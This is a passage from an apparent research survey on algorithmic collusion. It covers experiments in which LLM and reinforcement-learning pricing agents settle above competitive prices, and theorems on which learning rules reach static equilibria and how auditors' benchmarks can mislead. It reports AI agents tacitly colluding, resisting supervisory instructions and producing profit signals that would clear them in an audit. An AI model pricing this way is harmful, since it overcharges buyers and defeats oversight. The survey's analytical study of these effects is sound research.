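The three agents settled at the monopoly price of 2.00, though they might have done so because it is a round number. The five agents never met the stopping rule, and the table gives the average of their lowest final prices. These prices looked almost competitive against the old benchmark but were at least 15% above the correct one. A real auditor could make the same mistake by not updating the benchmark when a new seller enters.

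GPT-5-mini behaved differently in five runs per set-up. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, which is 57% above the Nash price and well above the monopoly price. If both charged that much, each would earn only 7% more than at the Nash price, for an index of 0.14. Two short-sighted agents averaged 1.05, which is below the static Nash price and barely above cost. An instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient pair's average to about 1.04. That left the sellers with almost no margin, so a firm would have little reason to use the instruction voluntarily.

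### Markets with different models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used inexpensive models to run four sellers in the logit market, with reasoning set to the lowest available level. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. The static Nash price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

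| Sellers' models | Average price | Average index | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT markets had an index below zero because most of their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left. A negative index normally suggests very low prices, so an auditor relying on profits would have cleared these sellers even though their average price was the highest in the experiment.

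Prices also varied widely around the averages from run to run. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the Nash price, and the rest settled higher. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini agent charged in the first round. Sellers in those four markets earned less than half of their Nash profit.

Mixing models did not reliably make markets more competitive. The market with two Gemini and two Claude agents had a higher index than the market with four Gemini agents or the one with four Claude agents. The market with one of each model had a much lower index than the average single-model market, but the difference was not statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixed markets.

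In markets with two or more models, the seller that pushed prices up usually did not gain the most. DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. Gemini agents started with the highest prices and tended to settle at the highest prices, which let rivals win customers by charging slightly less.

After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%, so an undercutter would often have kept its gain. If four sellers are at the monopoly price and one drops to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices seem to have lasted in many of these markets because the agents rarely tried such a cut, rather than because retaliation made it unprofitable.

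Outside supervision also affected models differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez ran a two-seller market in which a supervisor either recorded the agents' prices, asked for one revision, or vetoed prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark, while requests for revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the benchmark under all three kinds of supervision.

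### Sellers that share one model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) mathematically analyses a market where two sellers take advice from the same language model. In each round, both ask the model whether to charge a high or a low price. The model leans towards one of these, and each seller receives advice that matches the leaning with probability ρ. The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results, making it lean towards whichever advice has earned more on average.

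Suppose two sellers each earn 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low price. If they choose differently, the high-priced seller earns 1.50 and the low-priced seller earns 3.50. Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges, so the only static Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the low price.

Now suppose ρ is 0.9 and the model leans towards the high price half the time. When a seller receives high-price advice, its rival receives the same advice 82% of the time, and the seller earns 2.73 on average. When a seller receives low-price advice, its rival usually prices low too, and the seller earns 2.27 on average. Retraining therefore makes the model favour high prices. The higher earnings come from the two sellers receiving matching advice, but the update is computed as if the high price itself produced them.

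Cao and Hu prove that the outcome depends on whether ρ exceeds a threshold. If r is half of what each seller earns when both prices are high, and both earn 2 when prices are low, the threshold is

[1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2.

In the example, r is 1.5 and the threshold for ρ is about 0.79. Below that threshold, the model learns to recommend low prices. When ρ is 0.9, the result depends on where the model starts. If it initially favors high prices more than about 8% of the time, it ends up favoring them about 92% of the time. Sellers who reduce the randomness in a model's output to get consistent advice raise ρ, possibly past the threshold.

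No one in this market punishes a price cut, so prices are above the competitive level without the strategies that define collusion. Cao and Hu's later title, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, describes this more accurately than the earlier one. The mechanism also requires the provider to retrain on data from competing sellers. Fish and colleagues excluded their agents' queries from training, so this mechanism cannot explain the prices they observed.

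### Several products and limited stock

Sellers of more than one product can collude by dividing the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) simulated two firms that could each sell two goods. The firms chose quantities, and the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity for sale. In the main set-up, one firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Lin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google, pairing each with a copy of itself for 50 rounds.

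In the static Nash equilibrium of this game, both firms sell both goods at a price of about 63, and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm sold only the good it makes more cheaply and chose the most profitable quantity, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800. In a single round, this division of the markets is not stable, because a firm could earn about 200 more by entering its rival's market.

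In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the goods completely, and neither returned to a market it had left. Buyers' surplus, the value they receive minus what they pay, was 73% of its Nash level. The profit-maximizing division would have reduced it to 67%. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

Specialization can be efficient when costs differ, so a firm's absence from a market does not by itself establish collusion. Here, the higher-cost firm would still have made 36% of the sales of each good under competition. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference too small to make specialization worth much on its own.

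*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studies another quantity-setting market, in which firms could also invest to reduce their costs. Language models, including GPT-4, repeatedly produced less than the Nash quantity when they faced each other, and prices sometimes reached twice the Nash level. The models made nearly optimal competitive decisions against opponents that always played the Nash strategy or chose the best response to past results, so incompetence is a less likely explanation for the high prices. In markets with several firms, requiring only the largest few to use best-response strategies restored Nash prices.

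Friedrich and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning agents can also learn to collude when stock is limited. They studied markets for expiring goods, where the competitive price can change as stock runs down and the deadline approaches.

These designs leave out buyers for whom marginal contributions give a usable price. Buyers in the logit market take at most one product, and in Lin and colleagues' experiment the demand for each good is independent of the other. Neither shows how learning agents would price two overlapping data feeds for a company willing to buy both. If the feeds were worth 10 and 9 separately and 12 together, the benchmark prices would be 3 and 2, and researchers could check directly whether agents learn those prices or start taking turns.

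## Which learning rules reach the static equilibrium?

Experiments can show that one pair of agents settles at a price of 1.47 and another at 1.80, but they can't show what an untested algorithm would do. For some broad families of algorithms, researchers can prove where repeated play must end up. Most of these proofs rely on regret, the extra profit a seller would have earned by pricing differently while its rivals' prices stayed the same.

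External regret is how much more the seller would have earned by always charging the best fixed price in hindsight. Calibrated regret is how much more it would have earned by systematically replacing each price it used with another, for example by charging 18 every time it actually charged 21. Each price can have its own replacement, so calibrated regret is never smaller than external regret.

### What low regret guarantees

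An agent has vanishing regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever its rivals do. A simple algorithm called exponential weights achieves this for external regret. It picks prices at random, but the odds of picking a price grow exponentially with the total profit that price would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives a limit on its regret. If a seller chooses among k prices for n rounds and can earn at most h per round, a well-tuned agent's average regret is no more than

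2h × √(ln k / n).

With 15 prices, that is about 3.3% of h after 10,000 rounds and 0.33% after a million. The agent must know what every price would have earned, although variants such as EXP3 need only the profit from the price the agent charged. The same survey describes how to convert any such algorithm into one with vanishing calibrated regret. The agent runs a separate copy for each price, and each copy learns the best replacement for its own price.

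If every seller has vanishing external regret, the distribution of the sellers' joint prices over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could earn more by committing in advance to one fixed price. If every seller has vanishing calibrated regret, the distribution approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could earn more by changing its price even after seeing the price drawn for it that round. Every static Nash equilibrium meets both definitions, but other distributions can too.

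*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a coarse correlated equilibrium can have arbitrarily high prices in the logit market where buyers must buy from one of the sellers. With a cost of zero and μ = 1, the static Nash price in that market is 2, and each seller earns 1 per buyer. But two colluding sellers could raise their prices without limit, since buyers never leave.

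Suppose both sellers charge 3 in the same seven rounds out of eight and 21 in the other. The table shows what one seller would earn per buyer under different policies if its rival keeps to this schedule.

| Policy | When the rival charges 3 | When the rival charges 21 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the schedule | 1.50 | 10.50 | 2.63 |
| Always charge 18 | 0.00 | 17.15 | 2.14 |
| Always charge 2.80 | 1.54 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
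| Charge 2.50 instead of 3, and 18 instead of 21 | 1.56 | 17.15 | 3.50 |

No fixed price does better than about 2.14, so the schedule is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A fixed price cannot follow the rival's price up and down. At 18 the seller gains a lot in one round out of eight but sells almost nothing in the others, and at 2.80 it misses most of the profit from the high-price round.

The schedule is not a correlated equilibrium, because a seller about to charge 21 knows its rival will charge 21 too and could earn more by charging 18. The calibrated regret is about 0.88 per round.

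The construction works for any target price, but keeping both prices at 100 or more would require an occasional price of roughly 11,000 under Nisan and Zerah's proof. Agents would also have to be built to play this way. For instance, each could follow the schedule and switch to exponential weights as soon as the other departed from it. They would then have vanishing external regret against any rival, even though their behaviour looks much like the retaliation that sustains high prices in a repeated game.

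Nisan and Zerah simulated two ordinary learning algorithms, exponential weights and the similar Follow the Perturbed Leader, for a million rounds in the standard test market. Both converged to the static Nash price.

### Agents that abandon losing prices

To explain this difference, Nisan and Zerah look for a property that the ordinary algorithms share and the scripted ones lack. After t rounds, a price b δ-dominates a price a if a would have earned at least as much as b in at most a fraction δ of those rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for any small ε, there is some δ above zero such that, over a long enough run, it charges δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of the rounds.

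This means the agent almost stops using a price once another price has nearly always done better. The agents on the 3-and-21 schedule don't do this. Charging 18 would have earned more than charging 21 in every round, including those when the rival charged 3, yet they still charge 21 one-eighth of the time.

Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding:

- Fictitious play, which chooses the best price against the rivals' past prices.
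- Mean-based algorithms, which drop any price whose average profit has fallen clearly behind. They include exponential weights with a fixed learning rate, Follow the Perturbed Leader and EXP3, as long as the agent restarts them over successively longer periods.
- Exponential weights with a learning rate that falls over time, which is not mean-based.
- Every algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret.
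- Any of these algorithms run separately for each of a finite number of situations, such as each possible pair of prices in the previous round.

If an agent kept charging price a when price b would nearly always have earned more, replacing a with b would have raised its total profit, so its calibrated regret would not vanish. The proofs assume that any two unequal profits differ by at least some minimum amount, which is true whenever the game has finitely many prices.

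A price is strictly dominated if some other price earns more whatever the rivals charge. Iterated elimination, an old method for solving games, deletes such prices, then deletes any that become strictly dominated once the rivals have fewer options, and repeats until no strictly dominated prices remain. Nisan and Zerah's main theorem is that in any finite game among domination-avoiding agents, the share of rounds in which they use a deleted price falls to zero.

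The agents in effect carry out the deletions by learning. They first abandon the prices that lose whatever their rivals charge. Once those prices are rare, the next group starts to lose almost every time, and the agents abandon those too.

In the logit market, the deletions start at both ends of the price range. If p is well above the Nash price and no rival charges more than p, a seller always earns more one step below p than at p. The highest price is therefore deleted first, then the next highest, and low prices are deleted in the same way from the bottom up. On a grid of prices no more than ε apart, every price that survives is within 2ε of the static Nash price. This holds whether or not buyers can choose to buy nothing, so domination-avoiding agents would also end up near 2 in the market where the schedule supported 3 and 21.

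Suppose the standard test market has 15 evenly spaced prices, from the Nash price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925. The steps are about 0.032, so by the theorem the agents' prices stay below about 1.54. But in this case the deletions remove every price except 1.473.

The Q-learning agents that reached high prices in the same market are not domination-avoiding, because they estimate long-run reward. They can learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a price war, so they may keep charging a price that earns less than a lower one would in every individual round. A domination-avoiding agent cannot do this, although it can remember last round's prices. Nisan and Zerah consider the main limitation of their result to be that sufficiently clever agents will not meet the definition.

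Keppo and colleagues' experiment with language models fits this explanation, since the short-sighted pair reached the static Nash price and the patient pair did not. But foresight may not be the only cause of high prices. Hartline and colleagues cite work by Banchio and others in which Q-learning agents with too little memory to learn punishments still reached high prices, because of statistical errors in the agents' estimates.

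### The two data feeds

The theorem can also be applied to a market with a market-clearing equilibrium. The derivation below does not come from the literature.

The two weekly data feeds are worth 10 and 9 separately and 12 together, and their benchmark prices are 3 and 2. Both sellers choose from a grid of prices that includes 3 and 2. When the buyer is indifferent, it takes the larger set, or feed 1 if the choice is between the two feeds on their own.

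1. A price of 3 always sells feed 1, and a price of 2 always sells feed 2, whatever the other seller charges. Lower prices earn less every time, so they go.
2. Feed 1 never sells above 10 and feed 2 never sells above 9. A price that never sells earns nothing, while 3 or 2 always earns something, so these prices go too.
3. Now seller 1 charges at most 10. Feed 2 at 9 would sell only if feed 1 cost more than 10, so 9 goes.
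4. Now seller 2 charges less than 9. Feed 1 at 10 would sell only if feed 2 cost at least 9, so 10 goes.
5. The same two steps repeat all the way down. The highest price left for one of the sellers never sells, until only 3 and 2 remain.

Domination-avoiding agents therefore learn the market-clearing equilibrium in this market. They could not learn to take turns at 10 and 9, because in its idle weeks each seller would post a price that never sells, although its benchmark price would have sold every time.

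Turn-taking also fails the weaker test of external regret. If seller 1 had charged 10 every week, it would have sold every week and earned 10 a week instead of an average of 5.

The tie-breaking rule matters more here than it did for the equilibrium. If the buyer tossed a coin between two equally good feeds, feed 1 at 10 would sell half the time against feed 2 at 9, so seller 1 would average 5. That is more than the 3 seller 1 could be sure of, so the deletions would stop with every price from 3 to 10 remaining for seller 1 and every price from 2 to 9 for seller 2. The agents might well learn 3 and 2 anyway, but this theorem would not guarantee it.

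The argument appears to extend to any number of sellers with one item each, if there is a single buyer with gross substitutes, no seller has costs and every marginal contribution is positive. Suppose every seller charges the highest price it has not yet eliminated. If the buyer leaves out an item, gross substitutes implies that it would also leave that item out if rivals charged less, so the item never sells at that price and the price can be eliminated. If the buyer takes every item, no price exceeds its item's marginal contribution. By this reasoning, agents in the three-file market would learn to charge 5, 3 and 2.

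The general submodular case needs a separate proof because, when gross substitutes fails, lowering a rival item's price can lead the buyer to take an item it had previously rejected. Markets with several buyers are harder still. In the six-item market where 38 and 100 are both equilibrium prices, neither price is ever deleted, so domination-avoiding agents that started at 100 could stay there.

### Learning that never settles at a Nash equilibrium

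The earlier warning from Hartline and colleagues, that average play need not converge to a Nash equilibrium, rests on an argument about information. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so a player learns nothing about its rivals' actions from its own choice and can do no better than its best fixed action. Hartline and colleagues call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if no player can beat its best fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium has this property, so players who consistently beat all their fixed actions cannot be at a Nash equilibrium.

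The paper then describes a situation in which a player with vanishing calibrated regret necessarily beats every fixed action. The player has three actions, and conditions are in one of two states.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| State 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose state 1 lasts for 50 rounds and state 2 for the next 50. Ignoring small errors, the player has little freedom:

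1. In state 1 it must choose action 1, because the state might never change and any other choice would then leave it with regret. It earns 25.
2. In state 2 it can continue with action 1 for at most 25 rounds, losing 1 each time. If it continued for longer, it would have done better over the whole run by replacing action 1 with action 3.
3. It cannot choose action 3 in state 2, because action 2 would have earned more. So it chooses action 2 for at least 25 rounds and earns 1 each time.

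The player ends with at least 25 points. Always choosing action 1 would have earned −25, and always choosing action 2 or action 3 would have earned 0. The player has therefore beaten every fixed action by at least a quarter of a point per round.

In the full proof, a second player replaces the changing state. This player has two actions, one very slightly better than the other, and is a smooth learner, meaning it shifts gradually towards the better action. Exponential weights, Follow the Perturbed Leader and gradient ascent are smooth learners, as are their versions with vanishing calibrated regret. For every run length T, Hartline and colleagues construct a game in which the record of play after T rounds is still a fixed distance from any Nash equilibrium. They take this as evidence against using Nash equilibrium as the standard for competition.

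This result is compatible with Nisan and Zerah's, even though many of the same algorithms are domination-avoiding, because the two results treat time differently. Nisan and Zerah keep the game fixed and let the agents play for as long as they need. Hartline and colleagues choose a new game for each run length, and can make the second player's two actions more nearly equal as the run gets longer, so that the second player is always still learning when the run ends.

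Each of their games, on its own, can be solved by deleting the second player's worse action, which leaves the first player with a single best response. If the second player uses exponential weights, it still chooses the worse action about 12% of the time at the end of the run. If the game ran five times as long with the same settings, that rate would fall to about one round in 22,000.

An auditor should therefore ask whether the agents have had enough time to learn. In the standard test market, learning is slow mainly near the Nash price, where the delay does little harm, because sellers gain much less from cutting prices there than at the monopoly price. When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925, one that cuts its price by one step raises its profit by about 0.015 per potential buyer. When both charge 1.505, one step above Nash, the same cut raises profit by only about 0.00015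 per potential buyer.

Suppose an agent uses exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.005, as in Nisan and Zerah's simulations, and its rival charges 1.473. By a rough calculation, the agent would need about a million rounds, or almost two years at one price a minute, before it charged 1.505 only a hundredth as often as 1.473. But 1.505 is only about 2% above 1.473, so the error in the meantime is well within a reasonable tolerance.

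The counterexample relies on one player being nearly indifferent between two actions that matter a lot to the other. Neither the test market nor the data feeds has this feature. But the counterexample still rules out a general guarantee that sellers with well-behaved software will be at a Nash equilibrium by the time an auditor checks.

### Price cycles

Some markets have no pure equilibrium for the agents to learn. *Price Competition, Fluctuations and Welfare Guarantees* (Babaioff, Paes Leme and Sivan, 2015) studies sellers who take turns choosing the price that earns them the most against their rivals' current prices. In its example, two sellers each have two identical units, which they can supply at no cost. The buyer values the first two units at 5 each, the third at 3 and the fourth at 1.

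All four units sell only if the price is 1, in which case each seller earns 2. Either seller could earn more by charging 3 and selling one unit, so that price is not an equilibrium. If prices move in steps of 0.50 and the buyer favours seller 1 in a tie, the sellers' best responses repeat the following cycle.

| Seller that just moved | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
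|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 1.50. At that point, seller 2 would earn only 2 by undercutting again, so it gives up the first two units and sells the third at 3. Seller 1 then raises its price to 3 as well, and the cycle begins again.

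Every price in the cycle is above the clearing price of 1, so an auditor who used the clearing price as the benchmark would flag both sellers in every period. Together the sellers earn about 6.56 per period on average, compared with 4 at the clearing price and 10 if they colluded to sell two units at 5.

Such markets are common in this model. Babaioff and colleagues consider at least two sellers offering identical units, where each additional unit is worth something to the buyer but no more than the one before. They prove that either every seller charges the value of the last unit and sells out, or there is no pure equilibrium. A seller with unsold units could cut its price very slightly and sell more.

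Deleting dominated prices still gives the auditor a usable benchmark here, although this application is not from the literature either. If each seller posts one price for both its units, a price of 3 earns it at least 3, whatever its rival charges. Prices below 1.50 earn less than that even if both units sell, so they are deleted. Prices above 3 are deleted one at a time, starting from the highest, because the seller with the highest price sells nothing. Domination-avoiding agents would therefore almost always charge between 1.50 and 3, the same range as the cycle. An auditor could treat 3 as an upper limit for competitive prices and still catch a cartel charging 5.

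The competitive benchmark for such a market could also be a random equilibrium, as it was for the two sellers with one captive buyer. Babaioff and colleagues doubt that this describes real sellers, whose prices they expect tend to stay close to recent ones. In a random equilibrium, each price is independent of the last, so prices often change a lot between periods.

For identical units, Babaioff and colleagues can also limit how much value goes to waste while prices fluctuate. Let n be the total number of units and M the largest number that any seller holds. After a limited number of price changes, the value of what the buyer gets never falls below

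1 / [1 + ln(n / (n − M + 1))]

of the maximum. In the example, this guarantees about 78%, and the buyer actually gets 13 of a possible 14, or 93%. If one seller held 90 of 100 units, the guarantee would be only 31%.

When sellers are unsure what the units are worth to the buyer, the guarantee falls to (n − M + 1)/n, which is 75% in the example and 11% when one seller holds 90 of 100 units.

No comparable guarantee is possible when the items differ, even for a buyer who adds up the values of its k favourite items. Babaioff and colleagues construct markets with s sellers in which the buyer gets a meaningful share of the available value only about 1/s of the time. These sellers respond only to current prices and do not plan to restrict supply. Lost sales and wasted value are therefore weak evidence of collusion in a market with price cycles.

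### When learning favours collusion

The algorithms that provably reach the static equilibrium evaluate each price by what it earns in the same round. Patient agents that remember past rounds have many other equilibria. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) examines which of these equilibria a learning process would favour.

In their model, each agent holds a belief about how its rivals respond to recent events and plays close to the best strategy against that belief. It learns in long blocks of rounds called epochs:

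1. All agents keep their strategies fixed for the whole epoch and record what they observe.
2. At the end of the epoch, each agent may run a statistical test of whether its belief fits the record. If the belief fails, the agent replaces it with a random new one.
3. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it but occasionally tries a new one anyway. The more the agent expects to earn, the less often it does this.

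The last rule determines the result. In a simple version, an agent that expects a total future profit of V tries a new belief with probability ξ^V, where ξ is small. If ξ is 0.01, an agent expecting 1 does so 1% of the time, and an agent expecting 2 does so 0.01% of the time. The agent with the lowest expected profit is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. As ξ and the testing errors approach zero, the agents spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest expected profit as high as possible.

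A designer can change which equilibrium the agents reach by changing how often an agent experiments. If one seller's agent experiments more readily at any given level of profit, the process tends to lead to equilibria in which that seller earns more.

Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. The learning settings can be chosen so that every long-run outcome is collusive, provided that some arrangement pays every firm more than the static Nash equilibrium does and that the firms are patient, have a long enough memory and observe each other's output accurately enough. In these outcomes, even the lowest-earning firm earns more than the lowest static Nash profit. When the firms have the same costs, their profits can come very close to the monopoly level. A longer memory never lowers the minimum profit that the agents expect under the selected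 equilibrium.

The agents' memory has to be long enough for punishment to deter cheating. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each earns about 1,111 per round in the static Nash equilibrium and 1,250 if they share the monopoly output equally. A firm that secretly produces more can earn about 1,406 for one round, a gain of 156, while each round of punishment at the Nash output costs it about 139. Deterring even very patient firms therefore takes two rounds of punishment, so the agents need to remember at least two rounds.

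Playing the static Nash equilibrium in every round is still an equilibrium of this repeated game, but the learning process does not stay there.

The process also requires coordination that independent sellers may not have. Wang and Wu note that their agents need shared epochs, coordinated restarts and information about the game. If rival firms had synchronized their software in this way, that alone would give an auditor reason to investigate. Wang and Wu also note that the number of situations each agent has to track grows quickly with the length of its memory.

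## When does the price comparison give the wrong answer?

The price comparison can raise a false alarm when learning agents settle above the static Nash price but none of them has a strategy that would punish a rival for undercutting. Some researchers argue that some of these cases should count as collusion. The comparison can also miss coordination because the benchmark is too high or because the sellers coordinate on something other than price.

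### Agents that stop experimenting too soon

Q-learning agents do most of their experimenting early, when their rivals are also charging almost random prices. An agent that later settles on one price may never learn that a lower price would now earn more.

Abada and Lambin found high prices among learning agents in a simulated electricity market. They called the outcomes "seemingly collusive" and attributed them to a lack of exploration, according to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021). Prices were closer to competitive levels when more firms took part or when the agents' exploration favoured competitive behaviour. Bichler and colleagues cite later work by Abada and others in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude.

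More advanced algorithms might therefore compete harder, but they can also bring back high profits. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) replaced Q-learning's table of estimates with neural networks and found that prices generally ended closer to the Nash level. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave rival Q-learning agents different learning settings, which made it difficult for all of them to earn more than the competitive profit. High profits returned when an agent also learned to model its rivals.

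When Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, a brief price war followed, which suggested that their agents had learned to retaliate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. On average, cutting the price for one round raised an agent's profit by 0.035 at first, then reduced its later discounted profit by 0.208. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, compared with 36% of cases in Frick's simulations, so the result seems to depend on the set-up.

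They then calculated each agent's most profitable plan, assuming its partner kept the same strategy. Switching to that plan would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already using their most profitable plans in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

The rival's reaction also did not depend on what provoked it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51. They also tested the agents against an opponent programmed to charge a high price until an agent undercut it, and the Nash price from then on. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents had undercut it. They also summarize earlier work by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, which showed that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same pattern of price war and recovery.

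In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues argued that the collusion is genuine, unlike the spurious high prices that result when agents start with overly optimistic estimates. They cited the price wars and the fact that the outcome depends on how much the agents value future profit. In their original experiments, about half of the sessions also reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at least for the prices the agents actually charged. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original, stricter stopping rule, the average gain from the best alternative plan fell to 10.4%.

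The two sides disagree about which price cuts a strategy must deter to count as collusive. About nine in ten of these pairs were colluding if deterring a single-round cut is enough, but only one was if no alternative plan can be more profitable. Comparing prices cannot settle this, because the price is 1.78 under either definition.

### Learning errors that line up

Even agents with no memory of past prices can end up charging too much. Bichler and colleagues cite Lambin, who shows this for Q-learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains one way it can happen, which the paper calls spontaneous coupling.

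In one of their examples, two firms with no costs sell the same product, and each can charge either 2 or 0.50. Total sales are 3 minus the lower price. The cheaper firm makes all the sales, and if their prices are equal, they share the sales. Each firm's profit is as follows.

| Firm's own price | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

A price of 0.50 earns more whatever the rival does, so the only static Nash equilibrium is for both to charge it. Two Q-learning agents that experiment occasionally can instead go through this cycle:

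1. Both charge 2, and each estimates that this price earns about 1.
2. One agent's experiments show that 0.50 earns 1.25, so it switches.
3. The other agent suddenly earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too.
4. Both now earn 0.625, and their estimates for 0.50 fall. Their estimates for 2 hardly change, because they rarely charge it.
5. The price of 2 looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

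Neither agent spends long enough at 2 while its rival charges 0.50 to learn how badly that turns out.

More frequent experiments break the cycle. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how many it takes in a game where two players each have 2 dollars and can keep the money or put it in a shared pool. The pool multiplies the money by g, a number between 1 and 2, and splits it equally. Each player does better by keeping its money, but both are better off if both contribute. If the agents start with identical estimates and choose at random with probability ε, the cooperative pattern can last only when

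ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

When g is 1.8, the agents would have to choose at random at least two-thirds of the time to rule out cooperation. Experimenters usually set ε, the share of random choices, at 10% or less, so cooperation remains possible whenever g is above about 1.10.

Alternatively, the agent could update its estimate for every price in each round, using what that price would have earned. In the example with two prices, its estimates would show that a price of 2 earns nothing when the rival charges 0.50, and both agents would learn to charge 0.50. Banchio and Mantegazza also consider a market with 100 possible prices, where the product costs 2 and buyers will pay up to 10. They prove that agents settle at about 2.03 or 2.13, both static Nash prices, if they learn about all prices equally fast and experiment only a little.

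Banchio and Mantegazza still call coupling a form of collusion, because its outcomes look the same as those of firms that punish undercutting but cannot observe each other perfectly. That is a good reason for an auditor to take such prices seriously, but it does not make the agents' behaviour a punishment strategy. A price cut leads to lower profits for both agents only because the rival's estimates change, which happens without the rival detecting that anyone has cut a price.

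*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies similar errors in bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn only from their own payoffs. The result depends on how often the two agents happen to make the same choice. In the example with two prices, suppose the rival charges the same price as the agent a share m of the time, whichever price the agent charges. The agent then earns m on average when it charges 2, and 1.25 − 0.625m when it charges 0.50. The high price looks better to the agent once m is above 0.77.

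Identical agents that never act at random always choose the same price, so neither ever sees what happens when only one of them cuts its price. Douglas and colleagues prove that, as a result, such agents always end up preferring the high price. Agents that keep choosing at random at a fixed rate never prefer the high price in the long run.

The outcome depends partly on luck for agents that experiment at first and then stop. If both agents choose at random for one round and then commit to whichever price has earned more on average, the chance that they both commit to the high price is 25%. That chance falls exponentially with more rounds of experimenting. Applying an approximation by Douglas and colleagues to the example gives about 6% after 20 rounds.

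This can happen even when the sellers' software is not identical. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games between UCB agents with different exploration settings and randomly chosen payoffs. In 41.3% of the games, both agents ended up preferring the high price. In a logit market with a static Nash price of 3, two identical UCB agents learned to charge 10, the highest price available. Random variation in demand generally brought their prices down.

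Constant experimentation prevents high prices for Douglas and colleagues' bandit agents but not always for Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learning agents. The difference probably arises because the bandit agents average all their past results. A new result therefore counts for more at a price they have rarely used, which makes up for the small number of experiments. The Q-learning agents give each new result the same weight. To predict the outcome, an auditor would have to know both how often an agent experiments and how it updates its estimates.

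### Demand models that leave out rivals

A seller may estimate how its sales depend on its own price and ignore everyone else's. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show that the resulting prices can end up almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. In one of their simulated markets, two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

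plus some random noise. The static Nash price is 1.56, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.08.

A seller that experiments while its rival's price stays the same learns that it loses 1 unit of sales when it raises its price by 1. But if the two prices have tended to rise and fall together, the seller appears to lose only 0.6 units, because it gains 0.4 units from the rival's increase. The seller then underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and charges too much.

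The formula shows how far this can go. Suppose that whenever one seller's price has changed by 1, the other's has typically changed by λ in the same direction. If both sellers ignore this, they settle at

2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4λ).

If the prices are unrelated, λ is 0 and the sellers charge 1.56. If they move in step, λ is 1 and each seller charges 2.08, the fully collusive price. If they move in opposite directions, the sellers charge less than the Nash price.

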